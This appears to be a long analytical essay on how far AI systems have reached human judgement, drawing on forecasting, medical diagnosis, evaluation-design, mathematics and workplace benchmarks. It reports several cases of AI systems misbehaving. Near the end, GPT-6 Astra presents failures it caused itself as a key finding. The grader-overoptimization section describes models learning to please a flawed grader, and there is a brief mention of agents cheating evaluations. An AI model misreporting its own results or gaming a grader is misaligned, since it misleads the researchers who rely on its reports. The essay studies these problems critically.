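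Agents may be getting better at noticing missing information and asking about it. In October, Meta's Muse Wonder led HiL-Bench, a separate Scale Labs benchmark that tests this, with a score of about 80. But asking a good question is easier in a test built around missing information than in an ordinary job, where the agent must first realise that something is missing. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) used their own organisation's work to get closer to ordinary conditions, and the best models averaged 65%.

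A win-or-tie rate near 100% on GDPval would be far above human level, since experts would almost never prefer a colleague's work to the model's. That would be a good reason to let AI write the first draft of nearly any well-specified office document. It would be little evidence against rare disasters, because a model could win 99 comparisons out of 100 and recommend fraud in the last. GDPval also leaves out much of each job. Its published tasks touch only 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted, and it excludes work that depends on talking to people or on extensive unwritten knowledge.

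Brand and Burnham expect saturating these benchmarks would change jobs more than replace them. People would spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers who use coding agents already do. Checking alone could take substantial time, since GDPval's experts needed an average of 109 minutes to assess work that took a person 404 minutes to complete.

Their prediction is more convincing for some workers than for others. A paralegal or a financial manager decides what needs doing, and even a perfect score on well-specified tasks wouldn't show that an AI could do that. A freelancer who makes product renderings from a client's brief makes far fewer of these decisions. If agents reached nearly 100% on the RLI at a lower price, clients who already knew what they wanted would have little reason to hire that freelancer. Other clients work out what they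 want by talking to the freelancer, and the RLI doesn't test those conversations.

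## Judgement that can be checked later: forecasting and diagnosis

Some judgements are uncertain when people make them but later turn out to be plainly right or wrong. Someone who gives a treaty a 70% chance of passing by June will know in June whether it passed, and a biopsy can confirm or overturn a doctor's diagnosis. These judgements are good tests for AI because nobody has to rate the quality of the reasoning. They also show how good the human experts are. Decades before general-purpose models existed, psychologists found that experts often did no better than simple arithmetic formulas.

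### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether experts or statistical rules made better predictions about people. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call the two approaches clinical and mechanical. In the clinical method, an expert thinks over the information informally, perhaps with colleagues, while the mechanical method combines it using a fixed procedure such as an equation. For example, to predict which patients will be back within a month, a hospital could ask a doctor to read each file, or it could give each patient a point for every earlier admission and every long-term illness and flag everyone with more than three points.

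Meehl had only a few studies, but most favoured the rules or showed no difference, and later research supported this. A 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found mechanical methods about 10% more accurate on average. According to teaching notes from the University of Minnesota, 63 of the studies favoured the mechanical method, 65 showed similar performance and only 8 favoured the clinicians. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) reached a milder conclusion, that mental health practitioners' predictions were somewhat less accurate than statistical ones across 67 studies.

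Training and experience had no measurable effect on the formulas' advantage over experts. That advantage was nearly three times as large in studies where the information included an interview, so meeting the person seems to have distracted the experts more than it helped them.

Experts probably do worse than formulas partly because they are inconsistent. A formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, whereas a doctor might read the same file differently on a Monday morning and a Friday night. The Minnesota notes add that people are overconfident in their conclusions. An AI model may not need to be very good to beat experts at this kind of prediction, since a sum on an index card could often do it in the 1950s.

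### Scoring a forecast

A single forecast is hard to mark. If someone says rain is 80% likely and it stays dry, the forecast may still have been a good one. Researchers therefore collect many forecasts and average their Brier scores. The Brier score of one forecast is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

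The last column of this table shows the average score each forecast would earn on events that really do happen 80% of the time.

| Forecast | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average if the true chance is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.18 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.52 |

For events that happen 80% of the time, a forecast of 80% gets the best average Brier score. An exaggerated forecast of 95% scores better when the events happen but much worse when they don't. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains that this makes the Brier score a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best by reporting what they actually believe.

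A low score doesn't prove skill, though. If one in ten events on a list happens, a person who knows only that rate and forecasts 10% for every event will average 0.09. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares models with the base rate of the questions as well as with each other. Scores from different sets of questions are comparable only after adjusting for the difficulty of each set.

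The formula also implies that if a forecaster's estimates scatter randomly around the right probability with a standard deviation of s, the average score gets worse by s². A scatter of 14 percentage points adds a penalty of about 0.02. Averaging four such forecasts with independent errors halves the scatter and reduces the penalty to about 0.005. This helps explain why the strongest forecasters, human or AI, are usually groups.

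### How forecasting benchmarks keep out leaked answers

Training text from 2026 may include the result of a 2025 election, so asking a model trained on it to "predict" that result would test its memory. Using a model with an earlier training cut-off doesn't fully solve this if the model can search the web, because a page that looks old may contain a later update.

ForecastBench, run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), avoids the problem by using only questions that are still unresolved when forecasters submit their predictions (*ForecastBench*, 2024). Because these questions take time to resolve, a new AI system appears on the main leaderboard 50 days after its predictions are submitted, though a preliminary leaderboard ranks it after about ten.

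Tests on past events are quicker but less trustworthy. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes a system that scored 0.108 on two rounds of ForecastBench that had already ended, against 0.111 for the human experts. The system's developers found leaked information in 1.65% of its search results. The gap between the scores was only 0.003, so a few leaked answers could account for it. The developers also tested the system on 64 markets that were still open, but acknowledged that these were too few to tell its accuracy apart from that of the market consensus.

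Tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus also use open questions and add new ones each week. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticises the series for offering only 48 questions for comparing AI with people. It also gives examples of questions in these benchmarks that have little practical relevance, such as those on podcast rankings or chess players' ratings.

### AI against superforecasters

The human standard on ForecastBench is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. This standard is closer to the "panel" baseline than to the ordinary practitioner. According to *AIA Forecaster*, even subject specialists are often poor forecasters in their own field.

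AI is quickly catching up with the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in late 2025 GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). The median member of the public had dropped to 22nd, from second a year earlier. By spring 2026, the gap between AI and the superforecasters was 0.017, or about a year of progress at the recent rate. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected a tie in November.

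In July, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, with one from Cassi AI at the top. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, but the evidence for parity was weaker.

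AI is still weaker on some kinds of forecasting question than others. ForecastBench generates "dataset" questions automatically from records such as share prices and economic statistics. AI systems matched superforecasters on these in May, and by July 17 submissions ranked above them on the preliminary leaderboard. "Market" questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events, such as whether a particular government will fall. FRI considers them a better test of human-like forecasting because looking up past rates helps less. Cassi's AI system was the first to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions, and one anonymous entry also ranks above it. In the spring, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) had put the best AI's score on these questions at 0.059, about 50% worse than the superforecasters' 0.039.

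Good Judgment's main objection, in *Not So Fast*, is that FRI compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. The superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, and the newest models have answered none of the same questions. FRI adjusts for the difficulty of the questions to make the comparison, and acknowledges that this gets less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

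*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a bigger doubt about the market questions, because forecasters are given the current market price, which is already a good forecast. Of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August, 442 scored worse than that price. None reliably beat it, although Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came close. An entrant that copied the price would therefore have ranked near the top. Matching superforecasters on these questions shows that an AI system can avoid making a good forecast worse. It is weaker evidence that the system can forecast well on a company's private questions, such as whether a supplier will deliver on time, because those have no market price to copy.

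Metaculus's results are also less favourable to AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimates from them that the best AI systems would score about 31 in July 2026, and top professional forecasters 36. The 31 is an extrapolation that adds nine months of progress to account for specialised forecasting software. Overall, the evidence from mid-2026 puts the best AI systems ahead of superforecasters on statistical questions and roughly level or slightly behind on one-off events. They are well ahead of the public on ForecastBench's overall ranking, and probably well ahead of most of the people whose forecasts organisations rely on.

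### Diagnosis one question at a time

Most medical tests of AI present the whole case at once, but a doctor has to decide what to ask first. Microsoft built a benchmark that includes this step, and its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, did much better than general physicians in a study published in *Science* in October 2026.

The study used 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, 2025 preprint). Each began with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or AI system could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A model called the Gatekeeper had the full case file and revealed a finding only when specifically asked for it. A second model graded the final diagnosis, counting it as correct if it would have led to largely the same treatment as the true diagnosis. The researchers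 also added up what the tests would have cost.

MAI-DxO has one general-purpose model play five doctors. One ranks the most likely conditions, another picks tests that would distinguish between them, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth watches the cost, and the fifth checks for errors.

One patient fell ill in hospital during treatment for alcohol withdrawal. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, treated the antibiotics as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO, running on the same model, included poisons available in a hospital among the possible causes, and its question about hand sanitiser led the patient to admit swallowing some. A test confirmed this, and the total cost was $795.

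EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results of the Science study:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard, physicians with textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% |
| Very hard, physicians without references | 83% | 22% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The emergency cases are more informative about ordinary medicine than the journal's cases, which the journal picks because they are hard and instructive. The journal's cases also cover more specialties than any one doctor could be expected to know, and a general physician would refer many of these patients to a specialist. Microsoft didn't test teams of specialists, and Nori and colleagues ask whether a hospital team would be the fairer comparison.

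The conditions mattered too, since access to references raised the physicians' score by 14 points. In the preprint, 21 physicians spent an average of 12 minutes on each case without references. They averaged 20%, but the best scored 41%. Each physician worked on about 36 cases, so luck probably doesn't explain all of that difference.

Most of MAI-DxO's accuracy comes from the underlying model. In the preprint, o3 alone got 78.6% of cases right, while MAI-DxO's standard version got 81.9% right with tests that cost 40% less. The five-doctor arrangement mainly improved the model's choice of tests.

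### What simulated cases leave out

None of the journal's patients were healthy or had a harmless condition, so the preprint couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would find a disease that wasn't there. Such false alarms could matter a great deal in a clinic. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have a serious illness, and a system catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would raise about 58 alarms, about 50 of them false.

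The simulated patient is also unusually helpful. Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, quotes Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." But the Gatekeeper answers in clear clinical language, so nobody has to coax information from a patient, perform an examination or notice fear. If a physician or AI system orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the Gatekeeper generates a plausible result. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its responses flagged only eight as potentially problematic and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis, so the simulation seems fair. The benchmark still doesn't account for pain, delay or the risks of invasive tests.

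Other evidence suggests that AI's advantage in diagnosis extends beyond this simulation. According to The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026), an April 2026 study found that OpenAI's o1, already an old model by then, outperformed experienced doctors at diagnosing real emergency room patients. This addresses the worry about artificial cases, but diagnosing patients more accurately doesn't guarantee better health. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. That study would still measure agreement with doctors more directly than it would measure recovery.

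Giving doctors an AI tool doesn't necessarily make them as accurate as the tool. In the ALLIANCE trial, 82 physicians from seven hospitals worked on difficult rheumatology cases, first alone and then with either a certified AI tool or ordinary search tools. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 22% to 33% in the AI group and from 23% to 35% in the search group. The AI group took 94 seconds per case instead of 206. The Conversation cites a 2024 study in which ChatGPT alone beat physicians who could use it. This fits Meehl's work on prediction, since an expert who can overrule a better predictor will sometimes do so when it is right.

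### Good prediction or judgement?

Agrawal and colleagues would count both forecasting and naming a disease as pure prediction, since neither involves working out what an outcome is worth. Choosing tests is closer to judgement because it involves a trade-off. But Microsoft's researchers settled much of that trade-off beforehand by putting a dollar price on each test, so MAI-DxO didn't have to work out how much a particular patient would dread a biopsy.

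This distinction also affects how to interpret older comparisons of doctors and formulas. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that differences between rules and clinicians probably come from different thresholds for calling a result positive. A lower threshold catches more illness but causes more false alarms. As with the liver biopsy, the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which a count of correct predictions doesn't measure.

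Treatment requires more of this kind of judgement, and the evidence on it conflicts. Andrew Parsons, the doctor who wrote the article in The Conversation, argues that physicians are still better at deciding what to do after a diagnosis. But *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Satalkin, 2026) compared the AI system Doctorina with eight physicians on 150 synthetic consultations in Polish, and Doctorina did better on both diagnosis and treatment. It put the right condition first in 82% of cases, compared with 57% for the physicians, and scored 84 for initial treatment, compared with their 61. Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model, did about as well as Doctorina on treatment. These scores show that AI can choose a sensible standard treatment, which is a large part of a doctor's work. They are weaker evidence of how well AI would advise a patient who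 would accept a shorter life to avoid surgery, because the test's designer made up the synthetic patients' wishes.

AI evaluators gauge how much judgement a task requires by how quickly feedback arrives, and by that standard a forecast that resolves in seven weeks requires barely any. Developers can shorten even that wait by training models on old questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* drew its sample from more than 600,000 resolved markets on the betting site Polymarket. A model that doesn't already know the answers could practise on thousands of them in a day, whereas a person has to wait for events to unfold. Diagnosis has similar archives of solved cases. AI's success in both fields may therefore owe a lot to this faster feedback, and it may not carry over to decisions that leave no such record.

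Brian Cantwell Smith's definition of judgement includes checking a description against the world, which these tests barely cover. MAI-DxO did something similar in the hand sanitiser case when it dropped the obvious explanation and requested information that wasn't in the file. But the Gatekeeper's answers are always consistent with the case, so the benchmark can't show whether the system would flag a blood result that came from the wrong patient.

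## Judgement that cannot be checked quickly

Research plans and philosophical arguments don't come with a record of right answers that a model can practise on, as forecasts and diagnoses do, so when AI is tested on them, people have to judge the results. METR added some work of this kind to its measurements in November 2026, and models were weaker at it than at coding. People who expect AI to reach human judgement soon and people who don't mostly agree that this gap exists but disagree about whether it will close.

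### Evaluation design and philosophical arguments

One of METR's tasks was to design a new AI evaluation, which METR's own researchers do for a living. The work involves choosing an ability worth measuring, finding tasks that separate strong models from weak ones, and closing loopholes that would let an agent score well by cheating. The goal is loosely defined, and feedback is slow because nobody knows whether an evaluation is informative until someone has built it and run several models on it. METR therefore had its researchers score the designs.

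Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, says METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but Kinniment and colleagues call them "borderline-useful". METR rated models of a year ago "clearly below the bar" on this task and newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". The two accounts may not conflict, since a busy researcher might still not build a design that just clears the bar. The ratings show improvement, but they have no units, so they can't show how fast it was.

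In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a similar test, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), on several Claude models. *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) describes LMCA as a set of more than a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. People have rated the arguments, so a tester can compare a model's ratings with theirs.

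Human ratings are an imperfect standard. Suppose half the variation in ratings reflects the merit of the arguments and the other half reflects the quirks of each rater. Two raters' scores would then have a correlation of 0.5, and even a perfect judge's scores would have a correlation of only √0.5 ≈ 0.71 with either rater's. This noise can't explain why models did worse than people, because it lowers the human score too, but a bias shared by the raters could. If the raters all learned philosophy in the same circles, another person from those circles would agree with them partly out of habit, and a model might lose marks for disagreeing.

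METR has much less evidence about judgement than about coding. When it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks but ran only a few tests of its own. These included LMCA and Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks, including LMCA. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

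The shortage comes mostly from how long grading takes. *Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes collecting tasks from engineers' ongoing work. An engineer saves a copy of the code and a rough specification before starting a job. Once the engineer finishes, an AI model turns these into a full task, an agent attempts it, and the engineer judges whether the agent's work could have replaced their own. By the essay's estimate, this would take less than 5% of the time the work took, or under two hours for a 40-hour job, compared with about 27% for GDPval's graders. But an engineer who has just solved a problem one way may be unfair to a different solution.

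### Passing the tests and finishing the job

People can grade the same piece of software with automatic tests and by reviewing it themselves, and comparing the results shows how much an automatic score can miss. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. When METR's reviewers looked at whole contributions, they found none that a project could have accepted without changes. The code often did its main job but lacked documentation or its own tests, or was untidy enough to cause trouble later.

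Newer models write much better code than that one, but the result is still informative because both grades were for the same tasks. METR estimated that repairing the code that had passed would take about a third of the time a person took to do the whole job, so the agent still saved some work. An employer would find it useful as an assistant, but the automatic score suggested that it could finish more than a third of the jobs alone.

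METR (2026) gives a reason to expect such gaps to persist. Developers can train models on any task that a program can grade, and they train heavily on these tasks. A benchmark of automatically graded tasks will therefore tend to overstate models' abilities, unless its designers can make the tasks more realistic than the ones developers already train on.

The gap may also be widening. In September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had not yet released, to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". Much of the evidence came from a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest scored by how fast entrants train a small language model. METR still thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen says the early answer from a separate Epoch AI test is no.

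### Why mathematics moved so fast

AI has gone furthest in mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in the field.

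AI hasn't succeeded by looking only for the results that are easiest to check. A single counterexample can refute a general claim and is often quick to verify, but among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The largest single batch of mathematical results from a model shows what a reliable check makes possible. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. About 63% of these results were full solutions, and another 27% solved special cases. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. For 42% of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn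 three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics.

The model failed on more than nine problems in ten, but that matters little when bad proofs are easy to discard. Suppose instead that the 4,000 attempts had been research proposals, 372 of them good, and that a grader approved 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. It would approve about 335 good proposals and 363 bad ones. More than half of its approvals would be wrong, even though it judges 90% of the proposals correctly.

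Finding a proof does involve something like research taste, because a mathematician has to decide which approach deserves another week, and no score exists for those choices. But a model can learn to make them from Lean's check of the finished proof, just as a chess program can learn which moves are good from the results of its games. Mathematicians had also already chosen the problems, and Lean can't check whether a problem deserves the effort.

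People also want more from mathematics than true statements. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expected no direct practical use for the October results, but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in them could do many new things with those ideas. Aaronson sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to leave the understanding to AI as well.

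### From trend to judgement

The case for expecting AI to acquire judgement soon usually starts from its progress at tasks like these. Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI is improving exponentially at tasks that a program can check.
2. Much of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every attempt.
3. Either the skill carries over to work that nobody scores, or developers can find good enough substitutes for a score, such as expert ratings, checklists, AI graders or outcomes that arrive later.
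4. AI will therefore reach human judgement too, after a delay.

The exponential growth is well supported for software, where METR's estimates of task length have kept doubling. The role of reinforcement learning is harder to measure, but the Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough estimate. Its top score has been rising more than twice as fast as the scores of non-reasoning models, which suggests that more than half of the recent pace depends on reinforcement learning.

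In a common version of the method, the model attempts a problem perhaps 16 times, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored above the group's average. If all 16 fail, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about an 85% chance of failing all 16 attempts (0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85). So even with a perfect checker, developers need problems that are hard for the model but not far beyond its ability. Without a checker, they can't tell which attempts to strengthen.

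Part of the recent speed may also be temporary. *METR time horizons* expected a slowdown once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. If a developer raises that share from 1% to 50%, reinforcement learning gets fifty times as much computing power without any increase in the total. After that, the share can only double once more. This is a good reason not to assume that the 2026 rate will continue for years.

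The premises are also not enough to establish the conclusion. Skill could carry over only in part, or a substitute for a score could work up to a point and then mislead. "After a delay" might mean two years or thirty.

### Does the skill carry over?

The best controlled evidence on whether training in one skill improves others comes from small open models. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 models trained to reason. Most of those that had become good at mathematics improved much less at other tasks. The researchers then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. Imitating worked solutions often made it worse at other tasks, whereas much of the improvement from reinforcement learning carried over to them.

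That supports the optimists on reinforcement learning, which matters most because the leading developers have scaled it up. But the other tasks were mostly questions with definite answers, such as science problems and planning exercises. Improvement on those shows that mathematical training can help with a different subject, but not that it helps where people disagree about what a good answer is.

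METR's grades for evaluation design come closer to testing that. Models went from clearly below the bar to borderline above it during a year in which their coding and mathematics improved enormously. Those skills may have carried over to evaluation design, but direct training on research tasks would also explain the improvement, and outsiders can't see what developers trained on. Epoch AI found that, for their general ability, Claude models were strong as agents but weak at mathematics. This is some evidence that models improve mainly at what developers train them to do.

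Todd is optimistic, arguing that people who dismiss AI's progress as limited to checkable tasks mistake AI being worse at a task for AI not improving quickly at it. Todd finds it hard to name any kind of task on which AI isn't improving rapidly, though progress may be slower than average in research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks AI has stood still outside mathematics and coding. It is weaker on how quickly AI is improving in those three areas, which are close to what people mean by judgement.

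### Substitutes for a score

If skill doesn't carry over by itself to work that isn't scored, developers can try to score that work. Todd argues that tasks vary in how easily they can be checked, and that the usual training methods still work on the harder ones, only more slowly. If human experts took 109 minutes to grade each attempt, as GDPval's did on average, grading 10,000 attempts would take about 18,000 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost $1.8 million, which is a lot for a university but not for a leading AI developer.

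A checklist, or rubric, makes grading easier still. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an AI model wrote a list of weighted criteria for each question, guided by a reference answer. A second model checked each response against the list, and the training score was the weighted share of criteria the response met. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, for example, a response that meets the first and last criteria scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. On a set of medical conversations, models trained this way scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on a single overall rating from an AI grader.

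Rubrics therefore extend reinforcement learning beyond work with one right answer. But the medical test also used rubrics, so the experiment shows that training on checklists makes a model better at satisfying checklists. Writing the rubrics also required someone who knew what a good answer contained. A rubric for a research proposal could fail in the same way as the checklists that the Remote Labor Index abandoned, because the proposal's most important fault may be one that nobody thought to list.

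AI graders without a checklist can be badly wrong. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge on the Remote Labor Index. The judge passed 43 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects, while human evaluators passed 15, so people rejected at least 28 of the 43. Training on the judge's verdicts would have rewarded bad work about twice as often as good work.

Training also makes a flawed grader worse, because the model learns whatever pleases it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let one large AI grader stand in for the truth, trained smaller graders to imitate it, and then trained a model to please the imitations. True quality rose at first and later fell, roughly following

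R = d × (α − β log d)

Here R is the improvement in true quality, d measures how far training has moved the model from where it started, and α and β depend on the grader. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, quality peaks at a d of about 2.7, and by 7.4 the gain is gone. Larger graders and more data delayed the decline. On this evidence, an imperfect score is useful for only a limited amount of training, and better graders raise the limit. A proof checker has no such limit, so developers can train against it for as long as they have the compute.

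Judging a model's predictions against later outcomes avoids relying on a grader's taste, and it seems to have worked for forecasting. A developer could try this with research archives by showing a model old proposals and rewarding it for picking the ones that later proved important. But the archives contain only funded projects, so they don't show how the rejected ones would have turned out. A model trained on them might learn to predict which ideas become popular rather than which are good, though predicting popularity is still useful.

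### A delay or a lasting gap

Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, made a well-known case for extrapolation in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (2025). He compared people who pointed to AI's mistakes and declared a plateau with people who dismissed Covid-19 in early 2020 because cases were still few. From METR's trend and GDPval, he predicted that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026, and that at least one would match human experts across many industries by the end of that year.

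Both predictions did well on the measures they were based on. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was about 12 hours, and the best win-or-tie rate on GDPval reached about 74%. Sceptics who expected these trends to flatten in 2026 were wrong. But GDPval and METR's older tasks came with clear instructions, so the success of these forecasts is little evidence about work without them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They don't deny that AI improves quickly on benchmarks, but they argue that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles the complex work that defines a profession. They also argue that much of the knowledge such work needs exists only inside organisations. AI would have to acquire that knowledge through use, only as fast as organisations can safely let it make mistakes. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he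 welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that some judgements have a ceiling not far above what trained people already achieve, because the world is too unpredictable. They forecast that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at predicting geopolitical events. AI's rough parity with superforecasters in mid-2026 fits this forecast, but it would also be expected if AI were about to overtake them. Even if the ceiling is low, AI could still match human experts by reaching it.

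Todd and Naam could be describing the same gap. Todd thinks AI is "a couple of years behind" on work that is harder to check. Naam rejects the extrapolations because of the more than thirtyfold gap between benchmarks and work inside OpenAI and Google. A 32-fold gap is five doublings, which take 18 months at METR's rate of one every 3.6 months. The main question is whether the work that is harder to check is improving at the same speed. The table assumes that the benchmark trend continues and shows the gap, with the delay in brackets.

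| Speed of improvement on real work | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as on benchmarks | 32-fold (18 months) | 32-fold (18 months) | 32-fold (18 months) |
| Half as fast | 32-fold (18 months) | 100-fold (24 months) | 320-fold (30 months) |

Even at half speed, the real tasks AI can handle would become ten times as long in two years, so Todd could point to rapid progress and Naam to a widening gap. Naam reports that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. That favours the lower row, but a few months of data from one company can't settle the question.

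Todd also makes an argument that doesn't depend on present methods. Better learning algorithms might let models learn judgement from far fewer examples, and testing whether an algorithm learns faster is probably a checkable task. AI is already best at checkable tasks, so it could develop these algorithms itself. Todd thinks this could happen in as little as a year.

There is some evidence that AI is already speeding up the search for such algorithms. A METR investigation, discussed in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), found that capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. Progress also depends on computing power and experiments, which AI doesn't multiply in the same way, so Cotra calculates that AI must have sped up the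 researchers much more, perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold.

If researchers spent a share s of their time on judgement that AI doesn't help with, they could never become more than 1/s times as fast, even if AI did everything else instantly. A tenfold speed-up would therefore mean that s was at most 10%. Either judgement took up little of the working day, or AI is already helping with it, or the tenfold figure is too high. The last is quite possible, because Cotra's calculation assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, and METR redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. If the figure is right and AI isn't helping with the judgement, Anthropic's researchers may be close to the point where faster coding no longer speeds up their research.

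## Tests on the real work of organisations

Some organisations have started testing AI on work that their own staff need done. These tests include much that benchmarks built from commissioned tasks leave out. Part of what a worker needs to know exists only in colleagues' heads. The aim can also change during the work. For example, if a partner asks a paralegal for a memo on a claim and the client then drops the claim, the memo is no longer useful, even if it answers the request perfectly. The person who will use the result also decides whether it is good enough, and may not be able to say in advance what they would accept.

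Outsiders can rarely repeat such a test because the work is usually confidential. Epoch AI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have published results, but all four build or study AI. Their staff do a lot of programming and have more practice with agents than most people, so AI may look better in these tests than it would in a law firm or a hospital.

### Epoch AI's own tasks

Hong and colleagues built their test from jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The model has to gather the context and use the tools itself. Epoch AI marks the result against a rubric of what it would require of an employee doing the same job. A score of 100% means Epoch AI would be happy to hand the task over to the model. Six leading models attempted work in five categories, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first with an average of 65%.

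In February, the Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho had tried to automate his own job. The models failed every task, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every one of the October results if an employee had submitted it, so the 65% doesn't mean that models now complete two thirds of such tasks. Models may also have earned their marks on the easier items. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

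In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other AI models in a pilot experiment, a small trial that helps researchers decide whether and how to do a full study. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an experimenter caps how many tokens (short pieces of text) each one may produce. Astra set the cap too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

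A mistake like this can reverse a result. Suppose one model reasons briefly and gets 60% of questions right, while another reasons at length and gets 80% right. If the cap cuts off 5% of the first model's runs and 39% of the second's, an average of 22%, their measured scores fall to about 57% and 49%, so the better model looks worse. The pilot would then mislead the researchers even if its code were sound and its write-up clear.

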